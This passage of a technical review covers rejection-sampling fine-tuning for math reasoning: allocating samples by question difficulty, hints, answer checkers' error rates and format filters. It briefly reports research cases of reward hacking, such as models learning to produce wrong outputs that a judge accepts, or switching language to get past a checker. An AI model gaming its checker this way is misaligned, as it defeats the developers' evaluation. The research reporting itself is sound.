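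| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained several points and the two stronger ones about one. Tong and colleagues think that in pre-training the stronger models had already learned most of what these questions could teach, so new questions would help them more than new solutions. On GSM8K, which is easier, all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower with Prop2Diff than with equal sampling, while Uniform matched or slightly exceeded equal sampling.

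A fix that takes less compute would be to ensure that each hard question has at least one solution. When Tong and colleagues added that guarantee to equal sampling, accuracy on MATH barely improved. But when they removed it from Prop2Diff in small training sets, many easy questions were left without any synthetic solution, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by about 8 points. Easy questions thus seem to need very few solutions each, whereas hard ones need many.

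### Working with a smaller budget

Few developers would generate 150 million samples for two problem sets. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling on questions the model has not yet solved. The model makes two attempts at every question, then ten at each unsolved question, then a hundred at each that remains unsolved.

On average this yields about 1.9 correct solutions for the pencil problem and 3.8 for the harder question. A question with a pass rate of 1% gets about one. The result depends heavily on luck, because a single early success ends the sampling. In 19% of runs, the harder question gets a correct solution within the first two attempts and ends up with only one or two.

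Liu and colleagues added data from this procedure to a set of longer, self-correcting solutions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. Compared with training on the longer solutions alone, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.0% on a 500-question sample of MATH and fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on the AIME24 competition set, a difference of one problem out of 30. They did not test the same mixture with solutions sampled equally across questions, so their results cannot isolate the effect of favouring unsolved questions.

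Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) derive a more principled rule in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*. Their objective weights every question equally, however many correct solutions it has, so extra samples serve to make each question's gradient less noisy. If a question has pass rate p and gets n samples, about np solutions survive filtering, and the variance of the question's gradient is at most G²/(np), where G measures the typical size of the gradient from one correct solution. For a fixed total number of samples, the sum of these bounds over all questions is smallest when n is proportional to G/√p.

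If G is the same for both questions, the harder one should get three times as many samples as the pencil problem, since √(0.9/0.1) = 3. Uniform would give it nine times as many. With 128 samples split three to one, the harder question would get 96 and yield about 10 correct solutions, while the pencil problem would get 32 and yield about 29. The kept data would still contain more solutions to the easy question, but the objective corrects for that by averaging over each question's solutions.

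At very low pass rates, the formula assigns ever more samples to questions that the model cannot solve or whose reference answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore multiply each question's variance by 1/(1 + α/p^β), with β at least 2. The best n is then proportional to G/√(p + α/p^(β−1)), which falls to zero as p does. With β = 2 and α = 0.0001, sampling peaks at a pass rate of 1%, and a question at 0.1% gets no more samples than one at 10%.

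The developer must estimate p and G from a preliminary batch. A question with no correct solution in that batch looks impossible and gets no further samples, so the batch size affects which hard questions continue to be sampled. Yao and colleagues found that a preliminary batch of 32 samples per question shifted more of the budget to hard questions than a batch of 8, probably because more of the hard questions had at least one correct solution.

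They tested the rule in an iterated form of RAFT that uses corrections from RL. The average score over five tests rose from 36.42 to 39.64 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, but only from 49.06 to 49.13 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model also reached a given accuracy two to four times as fast, measured in training updates rather than in samples. As in Tong et al.'s results, the gain in final accuracy almost disappeared for the stronger model.

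A developer can also rebalance data without drawing more samples. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with two kinds of resampling:

- Clipping keeps at most four correct solutions per question.
- Repetition copies a question's correct solutions until it has as many as there were samples.
- Weighted resampling gives a question one more attempt for each failed one.
- Guided resampling cuts a successful solution into four steps and has the model continue from different points in it, for questions with few successes.

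Weighted resampling gives hard questions more new attempts, but few of those attempts succeed. A question with K samples has K(1 − p) failures on average. The rule makes one new attempt for each failure, and these succeed at rate p, so it adds Kp(1 − p) solutions. With eight samples each, the pencil problem and the harder question both gain 0.72 solutions on average, and the harder question's share of the data rises only from 10% to 16%. Clipping does about as well here without any new samples. Repetition gives both questions the same share, provided that the harder one has at least one correct solution to copy.

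Guo and colleagues tested the four methods on two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL2.5-4B, with 8 and 16 samples per question. Averaged over three tests, repetition beat ordinary self-training by 0.9 to 2.3 points across the four combinations of model and sample count, and guided resampling beat it by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Clipping and weighted resampling raised accuracy in three combinations and lowered it in the fourth, InternVL with 16 samples. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 3.86 points, but the largest average gain in its results table is 2.58.

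For Qwen with 16 samples, repetition reduced the easiest level from 51.1% of the data to 24.8% and raised the hardest from 1.5% to 6.6%. The hardest level remained small because questions the model never solves have no correct solutions to repeat. Copies add no new reasoning, and Guo and colleagues warn that too many can cause overfitting.

Spreading forty samples over five rounds, eight per round, gave InternVL an average score of 49.68, compared with 48.13 when all forty were drawn at once. The model changes between rounds, so its samples vary more than they would in a single large batch. Adding repetition to the five-round data raised the average to 51.47.

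Koh and colleagues change which questions the model attempts in each round. Their program queues questions by how long ago they were last sampled, oldest first, and breaks ties by putting those with the lowest recent pass rate first. Sampling stops once the round has enough correct solutions to train on. A second rule keeps the questions from getting hard too quickly while the model is weak. If the model's training accuracy is α, only a share α² of the questions just sampled move to the back of the queue, and the rest keep their old priority. At 50% accuracy, three quarters of those questions, including easy ones, can therefore be sampled again immediately. The method had the highest test accuracy on all six datasets tested and used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate alternative.

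### Giving the model a hint

Hints raise the pass rate, so a hard question needs fewer samples. Zelikman and colleagues used answer hints in STaR, with the most dramatic effect when the model added long numbers digit by digit. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from below 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next.

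On other tasks, the benefit of hints depended on how many questions they added. They added 8.5% of the training questions on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but only 0.5% on GSM8K, where it rose by 0.6 points. The GSM8K run with hints also ran for ten more rounds, so even that small gain may have another cause.

An answer hint could replace rejection sampling if a model that knew the answer wrote each solution in proportion to how often it would have found that solution unaided. Its output would then follow the filtered distribution q without any rejected samples. Yao and colleagues point out that language models do not work this way. The text a model writes after reading the answer follows a different distribution and may not contain the reasoning needed to find the answer.

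Ding and colleagues compared answer hints with three richer kinds in a method called Guided Self-Improvement. In each round, the model first makes eight unaided attempts at every question. If fewer than half succeed, it gets up to eight more attempts with one of these hints:

- the reference answer;
- a complete human-written solution;
- feedback from a stronger model, here Llama3-70B-Instruct, on the failed attempt;
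- the opening steps of the human solution, with more steps after each failure.

For the pencil problem, a partial solution might supply 3 × 12 = 36 and leave the subtraction to the model. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, including a run without hints, with up to 128 further attempts at each hard question. The first accuracy column averages three tests whose training questions were used in the runs, and the second averages three other tests.

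| Method | Samples drawn | Questions solved | Accuracy, same datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts, no hints | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.87 | 39.09 |
| Up to 128 more attempts, no hints | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.55 | 39.32 |
| Answer | 0.31 million | 98.5% | 38.71 | 40.15 |
| Complete solution | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.14 | 41.08 |
| Feedback from a stronger model | 0.31 million | 97.3% | 39.34 | 41.12 |
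| Partial solution | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.64 | 41.33 |

All four types of hint beat brute-force sampling with about a quarter of the samples. The model solved the fewest questions when given partial solutions, yet training on the results produced the best model. Partial solutions also ranked first on the original datasets for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and second to the stronger model's feedback for DeepSeekMath-7B. For Llama2-7B, partial solutions covered 82.0% of the questions and led to an accuracy of 25.91, while answer hints covered 99.0% and led to 23.44.

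High coverage is little evidence of sound reasoning when the prompt contains the answer, because a model can write a few loosely related steps, state the given number and pass the checker. A correct answer produced without a hint is at least some evidence that the steps before it worked.

In preliminary experiments, Yao and colleagues found that models given the answer often wrote a wrong reasoning path and then stated the correct result anyway. Koh and colleagues switched off answer hints on their mathematics datasets because the hints made the models noticeably worse. Ding and colleagues found that models shown a complete solution tended to skip steps, which they call hint short-cutting.

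None of them measured how many hinted solutions were sound, and the results are mixed. Answer hints helped on CommonsenseQA and in most of Ding et al.'s comparisons. They may work better with more capable models, which can more easily construct a real argument for a known result. When Ding et al. compared model sizes, answer hints raised accuracy on the original datasets by 0.6 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 13-billion-parameter one.

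Partial solutions avoid the worst of the problem because the model must still finish the solution itself, and the checker can test the result. Their advantage may also come from the human-written steps they add to the training data. The method needs a worked solution for each question, which many datasets lack. Guo et al.'s guided resampling instead takes the opening steps from the model's own successes, so it needs no human solutions but cannot help with questions the model has never solved.

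Another option is to reverse the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) takes questions that a model cannot solve and rewrites them so that the model reasons backwards from the result to one of the original quantities. A version of the pencil problem might state that Lena has 28 pencils left and ask how many boxes she bought. The prompt now includes the original answer, which helps the model, but the checker compares the model's response with a number that is not in the prompt. A question with m quantities yields up to 2m variants. The paper tested these variants in RL and concluded that hard questions can become useful in this form. An RFT run could train on the same variants, although a model that learns to find the number of boxes may still fail on the original question.

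### What later experiments confirm

Tong et al. and Ding et al. published their results in 2024, and the models they trained are now far behind the best. Their finding that equal sampling neglects hard questions has held up in later counts by Koh et al. and Guo et al.

Later work, some of it on related training methods, also supports giving hard questions extra weight. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trained a model to formulate optimisation problems and compared three mixtures of easy, medium and hard tasks. A mixture with 50% hard and 20% easy tasks gave the best results. Mixtures that favoured easy or medium tasks did worse, and putting easy tasks first hurt performance most on the difficult tests. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) also favours harder problems when selecting data. It splits each source of problems into an easier and a harder cluster, discards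 the easier one, and draws more examples from sources whose remaining problems are harder on average.

Chaudhry's comparison gives more qualified support. RFT on a mixture of easy, medium and hard questions scored 3.7 points higher than RFT on easy questions alone, despite using about a third as many tokens. But the mixture did not make the model better at hard questions. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test questions, and the RFT models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. The base model could solve 98% of a sample of test questions when given 64 attempts at each, so it already had the ability. Only about 7% of the RFT data came from hard questions, and Chaudhry did not test whether a more balanced set would have helped.

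He did test removing questions that the base model had solved in all or none of eight preliminary attempts. This lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, although repeating an evaluation on a different machine could shift a score by almost as much. The rule removed 20 of the 34 hard questions, but eight attempts are too few to tell whether a question is hopeless or just difficult. With 192 samples per question, most of the 20 would have yielded at least one correct solution, since only five questions in the whole mixture yielded none.

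RL has a similar bias. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that RL mostly made correct solutions more likely on problems the original model could already solve, and less likely on other problems. Average accuracy kept rising, but pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 training steps. To counter this, they trained only on problems where a correct solution was unlikely and added a penalty for losing earlier behaviour.

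More sampling has a different effect in RL, because RL also trains on wrong responses. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), repeatedly sampling hard questions mainly teaches a model to avoid its wrong responses, so the paper's method gives the rare correct ones extra weight. RFT discards wrong responses before training, and each additional correct solution already adds to the question's weight.

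Small gains in this literature need several training runs to be convincing. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), RFT on a targeted selection of solutions reached 42.93% on hard geometry problems with one random seed and 36.96% with another. In the paper's wider tests, changing the training or data seed shifted RFT results on hard problems by 4 to 8 points. Many rebalancing methods report gains of one to three points, which are smaller than this variation.

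### When extra sampling backfires

A question with a wrong reference answer looks like a very hard one because the checker accepts few of the model's solutions. Suppose the answer key for the pencil problem says 36, the number of pencils before Lena gives any away. The checker then rejects every correct solution and accepts those that skip the last step. If the model skips it in 1% of samples, equal sampling with 64 attempts will probably keep one flawed solution or none. Uniform, which is meant to help with hard questions, would collect 40 of them, or about 20 with a cap of 2,048 samples. This would make the error one of the better-represented patterns in the training data.

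Caps and penalties limit the damage from noisy or mislabeled questions. Tong and colleagues introduced their cap partly because sampling might otherwise never end on noisy questions, and Yao and colleagues cite label errors as a reason for their penalty at low pass rates. Both measures also limit sampling on questions that are truly hard, because the pass rate alone cannot distinguish them from noisy or mislabeled ones.

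*Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that on some problems the model failed often but gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. The paper attributes this to a systematic misunderstanding by the model, but a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. Checking such questions by hand before sampling them further would take little effort compared with thousands of wasted attempts.

Lucky guesses cause a similar problem even when the answer key is right. Suppose 1% of samples on a question solve it properly and another 2% reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Two thirds of the accepted solutions are then invalid, however many samples the developer draws. Drawing 64 samples for every question would add about one invalid solution to this question's training data, while Uniform would add about 27 and Prop2Diff about 124.

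When Koh and colleagues prioritized hard questions without limiting the difficulty for weak models, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning behind correct answers 9% more often on average than with ordinary sampling. This led them to add the rule that mixes in easier questions early on.

Ding et al.'s brute-force runs may contain another example. When they raised the limit on extra attempts from 64 to 128, all four models solved more training questions. But accuracy on the MATH test fell from 14.40% to 9.68% for Llama3-8B and from 33.08% to 25.82% for DeepSeekMath-7B, and barely changed for the other two. They did not inspect the additional solutions, so the drops may have causes other than bad reasoning, such as ordinary variation between runs.

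Lucky guesses are a particular problem on multiple-choice questions, where a cap does not prevent them. With five options, blind guessing reaches the Uniform target of 40 solutions after about 200 samples. The question would then count as fully covered even if the model could not solve it.

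## Checking final answers without rejecting correct ones

Drawing thousands of samples for a hard question doesn't help if the filter rejects every correct one. Answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but in one comparison, three common checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, often because the model had written the answer differently from the reference.

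### From a solution to a verdict

A checker first extracts the final answer from the solution, often by looking for a box that the prompt told the model to put around it. It then normalises the answer, which means removing differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer, in one or more of these ways:

- A string comparison requires the same characters in the same order.
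- A numeric comparison turns both answers into numbers and allows a small difference.
- A symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal, for instance by simplifying their difference to zero.

Suppose the reference answer is 3/4 and the model's box contains "0.75." with a full stop. Normalisation should remove the full stop. A string comparison would still reject 0.75, but a numeric comparison would accept it. If the full stop stays, the numeric comparison may fail to parse the answer. Some checkers then report an error instead of a rejection, but a filter that keeps only accepted solutions discards the solution either way.

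A checker can extract the wrong number from a response. On the pencil problem, a checker that takes the last whole number would reject the correct response "Lena has 28 of her 36 pencils left" because it extracts 36, and would accept the incorrect response "The answer is 7 and not 28". In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the extraction method alone can shift measured accuracy on MATH by up to 10 points.

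The table shows pairs of equivalent answers that a checker can wrongly treat as different. The first pair is made up, and the others come from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Reference answer | Model's answer | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 of her 36 pencils | Extract the right number |
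| f(x) = 2 x | f(x)=2x | Ignore spaces |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Supply the missing unit |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Translate an inequality into an interval |
| 6 1/64 | 6.015625 | Convert a mixed number |
| x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t | Match coordinates without labels |
| C(n, 4) | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | Expand the binomial coefficient |
| π/4 | 45° | Convert radians to degrees |
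| 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | Know that a joule is a newton-metre |

Tidier string handling would fix some of these, but others depend on the question. A bare 18.8 is right if the question asks for an angle in degrees, but a rule that compares only the two answers doesn't take the question into account. Xu and colleagues also list 1.3% as a correct answer where the reference is 1.27%. Whether it is correct depends on the precision required, so a rule loose enough to accept it will also accept some wrong answers.

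### How often checkers reject correct answers

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. False positives lower precision and false negatives lower recall.

Huang and colleagues measured both. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label the answers right or wrong. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

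They then tested three rule-based checkers on answers from one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was 99% or higher on every dataset. Average recall was 86% for a checker that mainly compares strings, and 92% and 93% for two that can interpret LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas. On a separate dataset of general science questions, the three checkers' recall fell to 35%, 58% and 47%, while precision stayed at 98% or above.

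Xu and colleagues looked only at rejected answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made four attempts at each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Xu and colleagues had two larger language models re-examine these and counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

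This figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The checker accepted at most about 774,000 of roughly a million responses, so it missed at least about 10% of the correct answers, consistent with the recall Huang and colleagues found. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference or the model's answer, followed by formatting and then notation.

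Recall can be much lower on other material. *StudyBench* (2026) applied its rules to 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B and accepted 11.0% of them. A language model then checked the 5,981 rejected answers and accepted another 1,753, many of them rearranged formulas or answers with a different name for the same unit or constant. If those verdicts are right, the rules had a recall of just under 30%, and the true pass rate was 37% instead of 11%. A developer who used the rules to decide which questions need more samples would badly overestimate how hard those questions are.

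A checker's settings also matter. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four configurations without using a model. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a final full stop. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest rates, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two settings of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify. These settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite. Under the library's default setting for LaTeX, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

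The test is better at showing which rules need repair. Its percentages are not estimates of how many real solutions a checker rejects, because rewrites of spaces and punctuation made up about half of the test for the default setting, and models do not vary their answers in those proportions. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four were not tested on exactly the same rewrites.

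### Why clustered rejections do more damage

Suppose a developer samples 16 solutions to each of four questions, and 40 of the 64 are correct. The checker rejects four of the correct solutions, so its recall is 90%. The table compares rejecting four correct solutions at random with rejecting four that are all solutions to question D. The answer to D is 3/8, but the model always writes 0.375, and the checker cannot match the two.

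| Question | Correct solutions | Kept after random rejections, on average | Kept after clustered rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 14.4 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 10.8 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 36 | 36 |

Random rejections leave the proportions of the training data unchanged on average, and the chance that they remove all four solutions to question D is about 1 in 91,000. More sampling easily makes up for these losses. Clustered rejections remove every solution to D, however many the model samples, so under the Uniform rule from Tong and colleagues, the sampler would use all 2,048 allowed attempts on D without keeping a solution.

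Clustering can also remove a method of solving a question. The polygon problem with the answer C(n, 4) asks for the number of points where two diagonals cross. Each crossing corresponds to a choice of four corners, so a solution that uses this fact will probably end with C(n, 4). A solution that adds up the crossings diagonal by diagonal is more likely to end with the polynomial. A checker that cannot match the two forms would discard most solutions of the second kind, even if they are sound. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured how often the form of an answer depends on the method, so the size of this loss is unknown.

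There is good evidence that rejections of correct answers cluster by question. Xu and colleagues found 87,000 correct answers among the rejections, and these came from only 40,000 questions, an average of about 2.2 per question out of four attempts. If the checker had rejected one correct answer in ten at random, questions with at least one such rejection would have averaged at most about 1.2.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimates a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group, based on 24,998 groups of eight answers by a small Qwen model. By the standard formula, eight answers provide as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. But the calculation pools easy and hard questions and relies on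 the checkers' own verdicts instead of human labels. Xin acknowledges that part of the correlation may therefore reflect shared difficulty.

It is less clear whether rejections of correct answers fall mainly on hard questions. Huang and colleagues found that recall dropped to between 78% and 88% on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging of their four datasets. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which they attribute to complex questions that only those models can solve. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, a model judging solutions without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of the correct ones in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Rule-based checkers may not show as large a gap, because they do a different task, comparing an answer with a reference.

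Checker errors can remove many questions from the training data. Xu and colleagues trained models with RL on 5,000 questions with low measured pass rates. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer among eight attempts for about 50% of the questions, while language-model graders found none for 35%. An RFT run on the same samples would therefore lose about 15% of its questions to checker errors. The share would probably be lower for a random set of questions, because choosing questions with low measured pass rates also tends to pick those that the checker marks wrongly.

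Many developers remove such questions on purpose. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, dropped every question with a measured pass rate of zero before starting RL. Ma and colleagues dropped web questions on which all eight candidate solutions failed, because they suspected missing information or extraction errors. Either rule saves compute on questions the model cannot solve. But if the checker cannot parse the answer, the same rule deletes a question that the model may solve every time.

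### Better rules and simpler answers

The easiest remedy is to normalise answers better before comparing them. In the study of Qwen answers, Xin had two people label 5,556 answers, with extra weight on those where the checkers disagreed. Exact string comparison matched the human verdict for 75.9% of them. Ignoring spaces and variant LaTeX commands raised this to 89.5%. For answers with units, exact comparison was right 60.3% of the time, while a rule that extracted and compared the numbers was always right.

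No rule did best on every form of answer. For answers ending in a full stop, the numeric rule matched the human verdict 75.0% of the time, while exact string comparison matched it 83.8% of the time. A developer therefore needs to test a new rule on each form of answer that the model produces, since a rule can have high average accuracy and still misjudge most answers of one form.

Looser rules can let in wrong answers. One checker in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. That tolerance suits rounded decimals, but it also accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could read when the reference was 10,000 or higher. Off-by-one errors are common on counting problems. Requiring an exact match whenever the reference is a whole number would reject these errors.

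The same checker's results show why answers it cannot parse should be labelled separately from wrong ones. It could parse only 87.3% of the equivalent rewrites, but it accepted all of those. Its false negatives on this test were all parsing failures, which a developer can find automatically and pass to another checker. The rules in *AutoVerifier* (2026) make this distinction by abstaining if an answer contains an unknown unit, conflicting final values or an expression they cannot parse. A new rule is added only if it gets no previously correct decision wrong on the construction examples.

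Developers can also avoid difficult comparisons by restricting the answers. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, note that some benchmarks use only questions whose answers are numbers or objects that a computer algebra program can read. This adds no false positives if the answers are hard to guess, but it narrows the range of questions. Requiring a box around the answer keeps the full range but rejects correct solutions that omit the box. Other format rules on the whole response have the same problem.

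Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that training on a narrower range of answers lowers scores. They used the same checker to train Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of 5,000 questions, one with simple answers and one with answers prone to false negatives. On a test of hard-to-check answers, the model trained on simple answers scored 53.0% and the other scored 58.6%. Their averages on three standard mathematics tests were 47.9% and 49.5%, respectively. The two sets also differed in their sources and difficulty, so the form of the answers may explain only part of these gaps.

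### Asking a model to recheck rejections

Xu and colleagues' TinyV adds a small language model to the rule-based checker. If the rules accept an answer, it passes. If they reject it, the model is given the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The model can therefore only add to the answers that the rules accept, and the added answers may be right or wrong.

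To build the small model, Xu and colleagues collected 638,000 labelled examples. Some were real rejections, and others were equivalent answers that a larger model was prompted to write. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 159,000 of them, half of which were correct. They also tried a version that reasons before judging an answer, but it was too slow for RL.

In RL, TinyV raised the average over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added 6% to the training cost. Most of the gain came from Xu and colleagues' own test of hard-to-check answers. On the other three tests, the average rose by 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gupta and Joshi point out that the paper does not report how many wrong answers TinyV accepts along with the extra correct ones.

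Huang and colleagues report that drawback for similar combinations. The table shows their results averaged over the four mathematics datasets, and the rules come from Math-Verify. The last column covers only answers that the model accepted but the rules did not. General-Verifier is the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained to compare answers, and xVerify is another trained model.

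| Checker | Recall | Precision | Share of recovered answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 92.9% | 99.5% | – |
| Rules, then a general 1.5B model | 95.7% | 98.0% | 68% |
| Rules, then xVerify (3B) | 98.1% | 99.4% | 90% |
| Rules, then General-Verifier (1.5B) | 98.8% | 99.1% | 90% |

Overall precision hardly changes, because most accepted answers have passed the rules. The last column is more useful for judging the solutions that rechecking adds. About a third of the solutions the general model recovers are wrong, compared with a tenth for the trained models. These errors matter most when the rules accept no solutions to a question, because all of that question's training data then come from the recheck.

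Using a small model alone, without the rules, can reject more correct answers. The general 1.5-billion-parameter model had a recall of 76%, compared with 93% for the rules, partly because small models overthink simple cases. General-Verifier did better, with a recall of 97% and a precision of 99%.

Large models can check answers very accurately without special training. Luong and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each final answer and compare it with the reference. This method can match equivalent answers such as "all real numbers except −4" and (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), which few rules would match. They compared the model's judgments with those of human experts on 800 solutions to olympiad problems. The model accepted one of 275 wrong answers and rejected eight of 525 correct ones.

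*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a model grader on 114 constructed cases based on MATH problems, including 14 changes of notation and six answers that were off by one. The grader's only error was accepting an empty answer, which a simple rule can reject before grading.

Other model judges are far less reliable. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues tested one on 500 MATH questions, and it accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

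As with lucky guesses, even a low false-positive rate can make wrong answers a large share of the accepted solutions on hard questions. If a question has a pass rate of 1%, 2,048 samples contain about 20 correct answers and 2,028 wrong ones. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in 275, as Gemini did, would let through about seven wrong answers, or roughly a quarter of the question's accepted solutions. A judge with a false-positive rate of 33.6% would let through about 680. The real numbers depend on the question, since a wrong answer that closely resembles the reference is more likely to pass. A developer can limit the damage by rechecking each distinct answer once and inspecting the answers that many solutions share.

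### What carries over from reinforcement learning

The error rates above apply directly to RFT, because the researchers measured them on fixed sets of answers. The training gains come from RL, so they are weaker evidence of how much RFT would gain. Xu and colleagues expect their findings to hold for methods based on rejection sampling, such as RAFT, but did not test this.

RFT leaves out rejected solutions instead of training against them, so an occasional random rejection does less harm than in RL. This advantage mostly disappears when the checker rejects every solution to a question, because RFT then has nothing to train on for that question and RL gets no useful reward signal.

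Experiments in RL also support the distinction between random and clustered errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added different patterns of checker errors to a simple task. Some patterns only delayed learning, while others made accuracy stall or collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would happen. Collapse is the least relevant result for a dataset filtered once, because it occurs when a model in training discovers wrong outputs that a checker or judge accepts and learns to produce more of them. If RFT stops after one round, the model has no later round in which to exploit those errors.

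A model trained with RL can also adapt to false negatives. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. An RFT model can learn an accepted format too, but only from solutions that already use it.

A slow judge is also a bigger problem in RL than in RFT, because RL has to grade new answers at every step and a slow judge holds up training. Huang and colleagues' combination of rules and a general 1.5-billion-parameter model raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. An RFT developer grades a stored batch once, so can use a much larger model. Requiring two large models to agree, as Xu and colleagues did to label their data, probably lets through fewer wrong answers than using a single small one.

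Whether to add a model's second check can depend on the purpose. *StudyBench* uses only the strict rules as an RL reward, despite their low recall, and reserves the second check for scoring finished models. For RFT, the same rules would leave out about 70% of the correct answers, so a recheck is easier to justify. It is most useful to start with questions that have no accepted solution, because recovering a single answer restores the question to the data.

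Rechecking also helps find what the rules get wrong. Cai and colleagues estimated the rate of false negatives during RL by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. An RFT developer could do the same before filtering and sort the recovered answers by question and form. If most of them are fractions or intervals, a new rule can fix the problem for the whole batch and leave the judge fewer answers to check.

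## Rules about format and intermediate steps

Many runs reject some responses with correct final answers because of rules about the language, layout or length of the reasoning, or tests of its intermediate steps. Each rule lowers the acceptance probability a for some correct solutions, and the damage is greatest when those solutions share a method.

### Language, layout and length

When DeepSeek collected the 600,000 correct solutions for *DeepSeek-R1*, it dropped chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks because the model's output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". None of these features makes a solution wrong. A chain that switches from English to Chinese for one step may still be sound. The rule against long paragraphs mostly affects layout, but the rule against code blocks can remove a method of solution, such as counting cases with a short program,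 even where that is the natural approach.

DeepSeek's results suggest that requiring a model to reason in one language slightly reduces its performance. During the RL stage before this sampling, DeepSeek gave the model a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly. Filtering may cause a larger or smaller loss than an RL reward does. The reward probably also meant that the later filter removed fewer solutions, since the model was mixing languages less by the time DeepSeek sampled from it.

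DeepSeek relied more on repair for the smaller set of a few thousand examples it used at the very start of training. It used rules to remove wrong answers, repetition and mixed languages. Another of its models then rewrote the remaining reasoning, translating any that was not in the language of the question, and people checked the results. Translation can preserve a method that rejection would lose, although the rewriting model may also hide a gap or add a mistake. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to improve users' experience, and it concedes that the unedited reasoning may have had potential beyond human conventions.

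Rules about length are common too. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), which is about answering questions on charts, discards chains with fewer than three steps or more than eight. This removes answers that ramble or have hardly any reasoning. On the pencil problem, the lower limit would remove the usual solution, which has two steps (3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 8 = 28), and keep the first-box solution, which has three. On a harder problem, the upper limit would remove the methods with the most steps.

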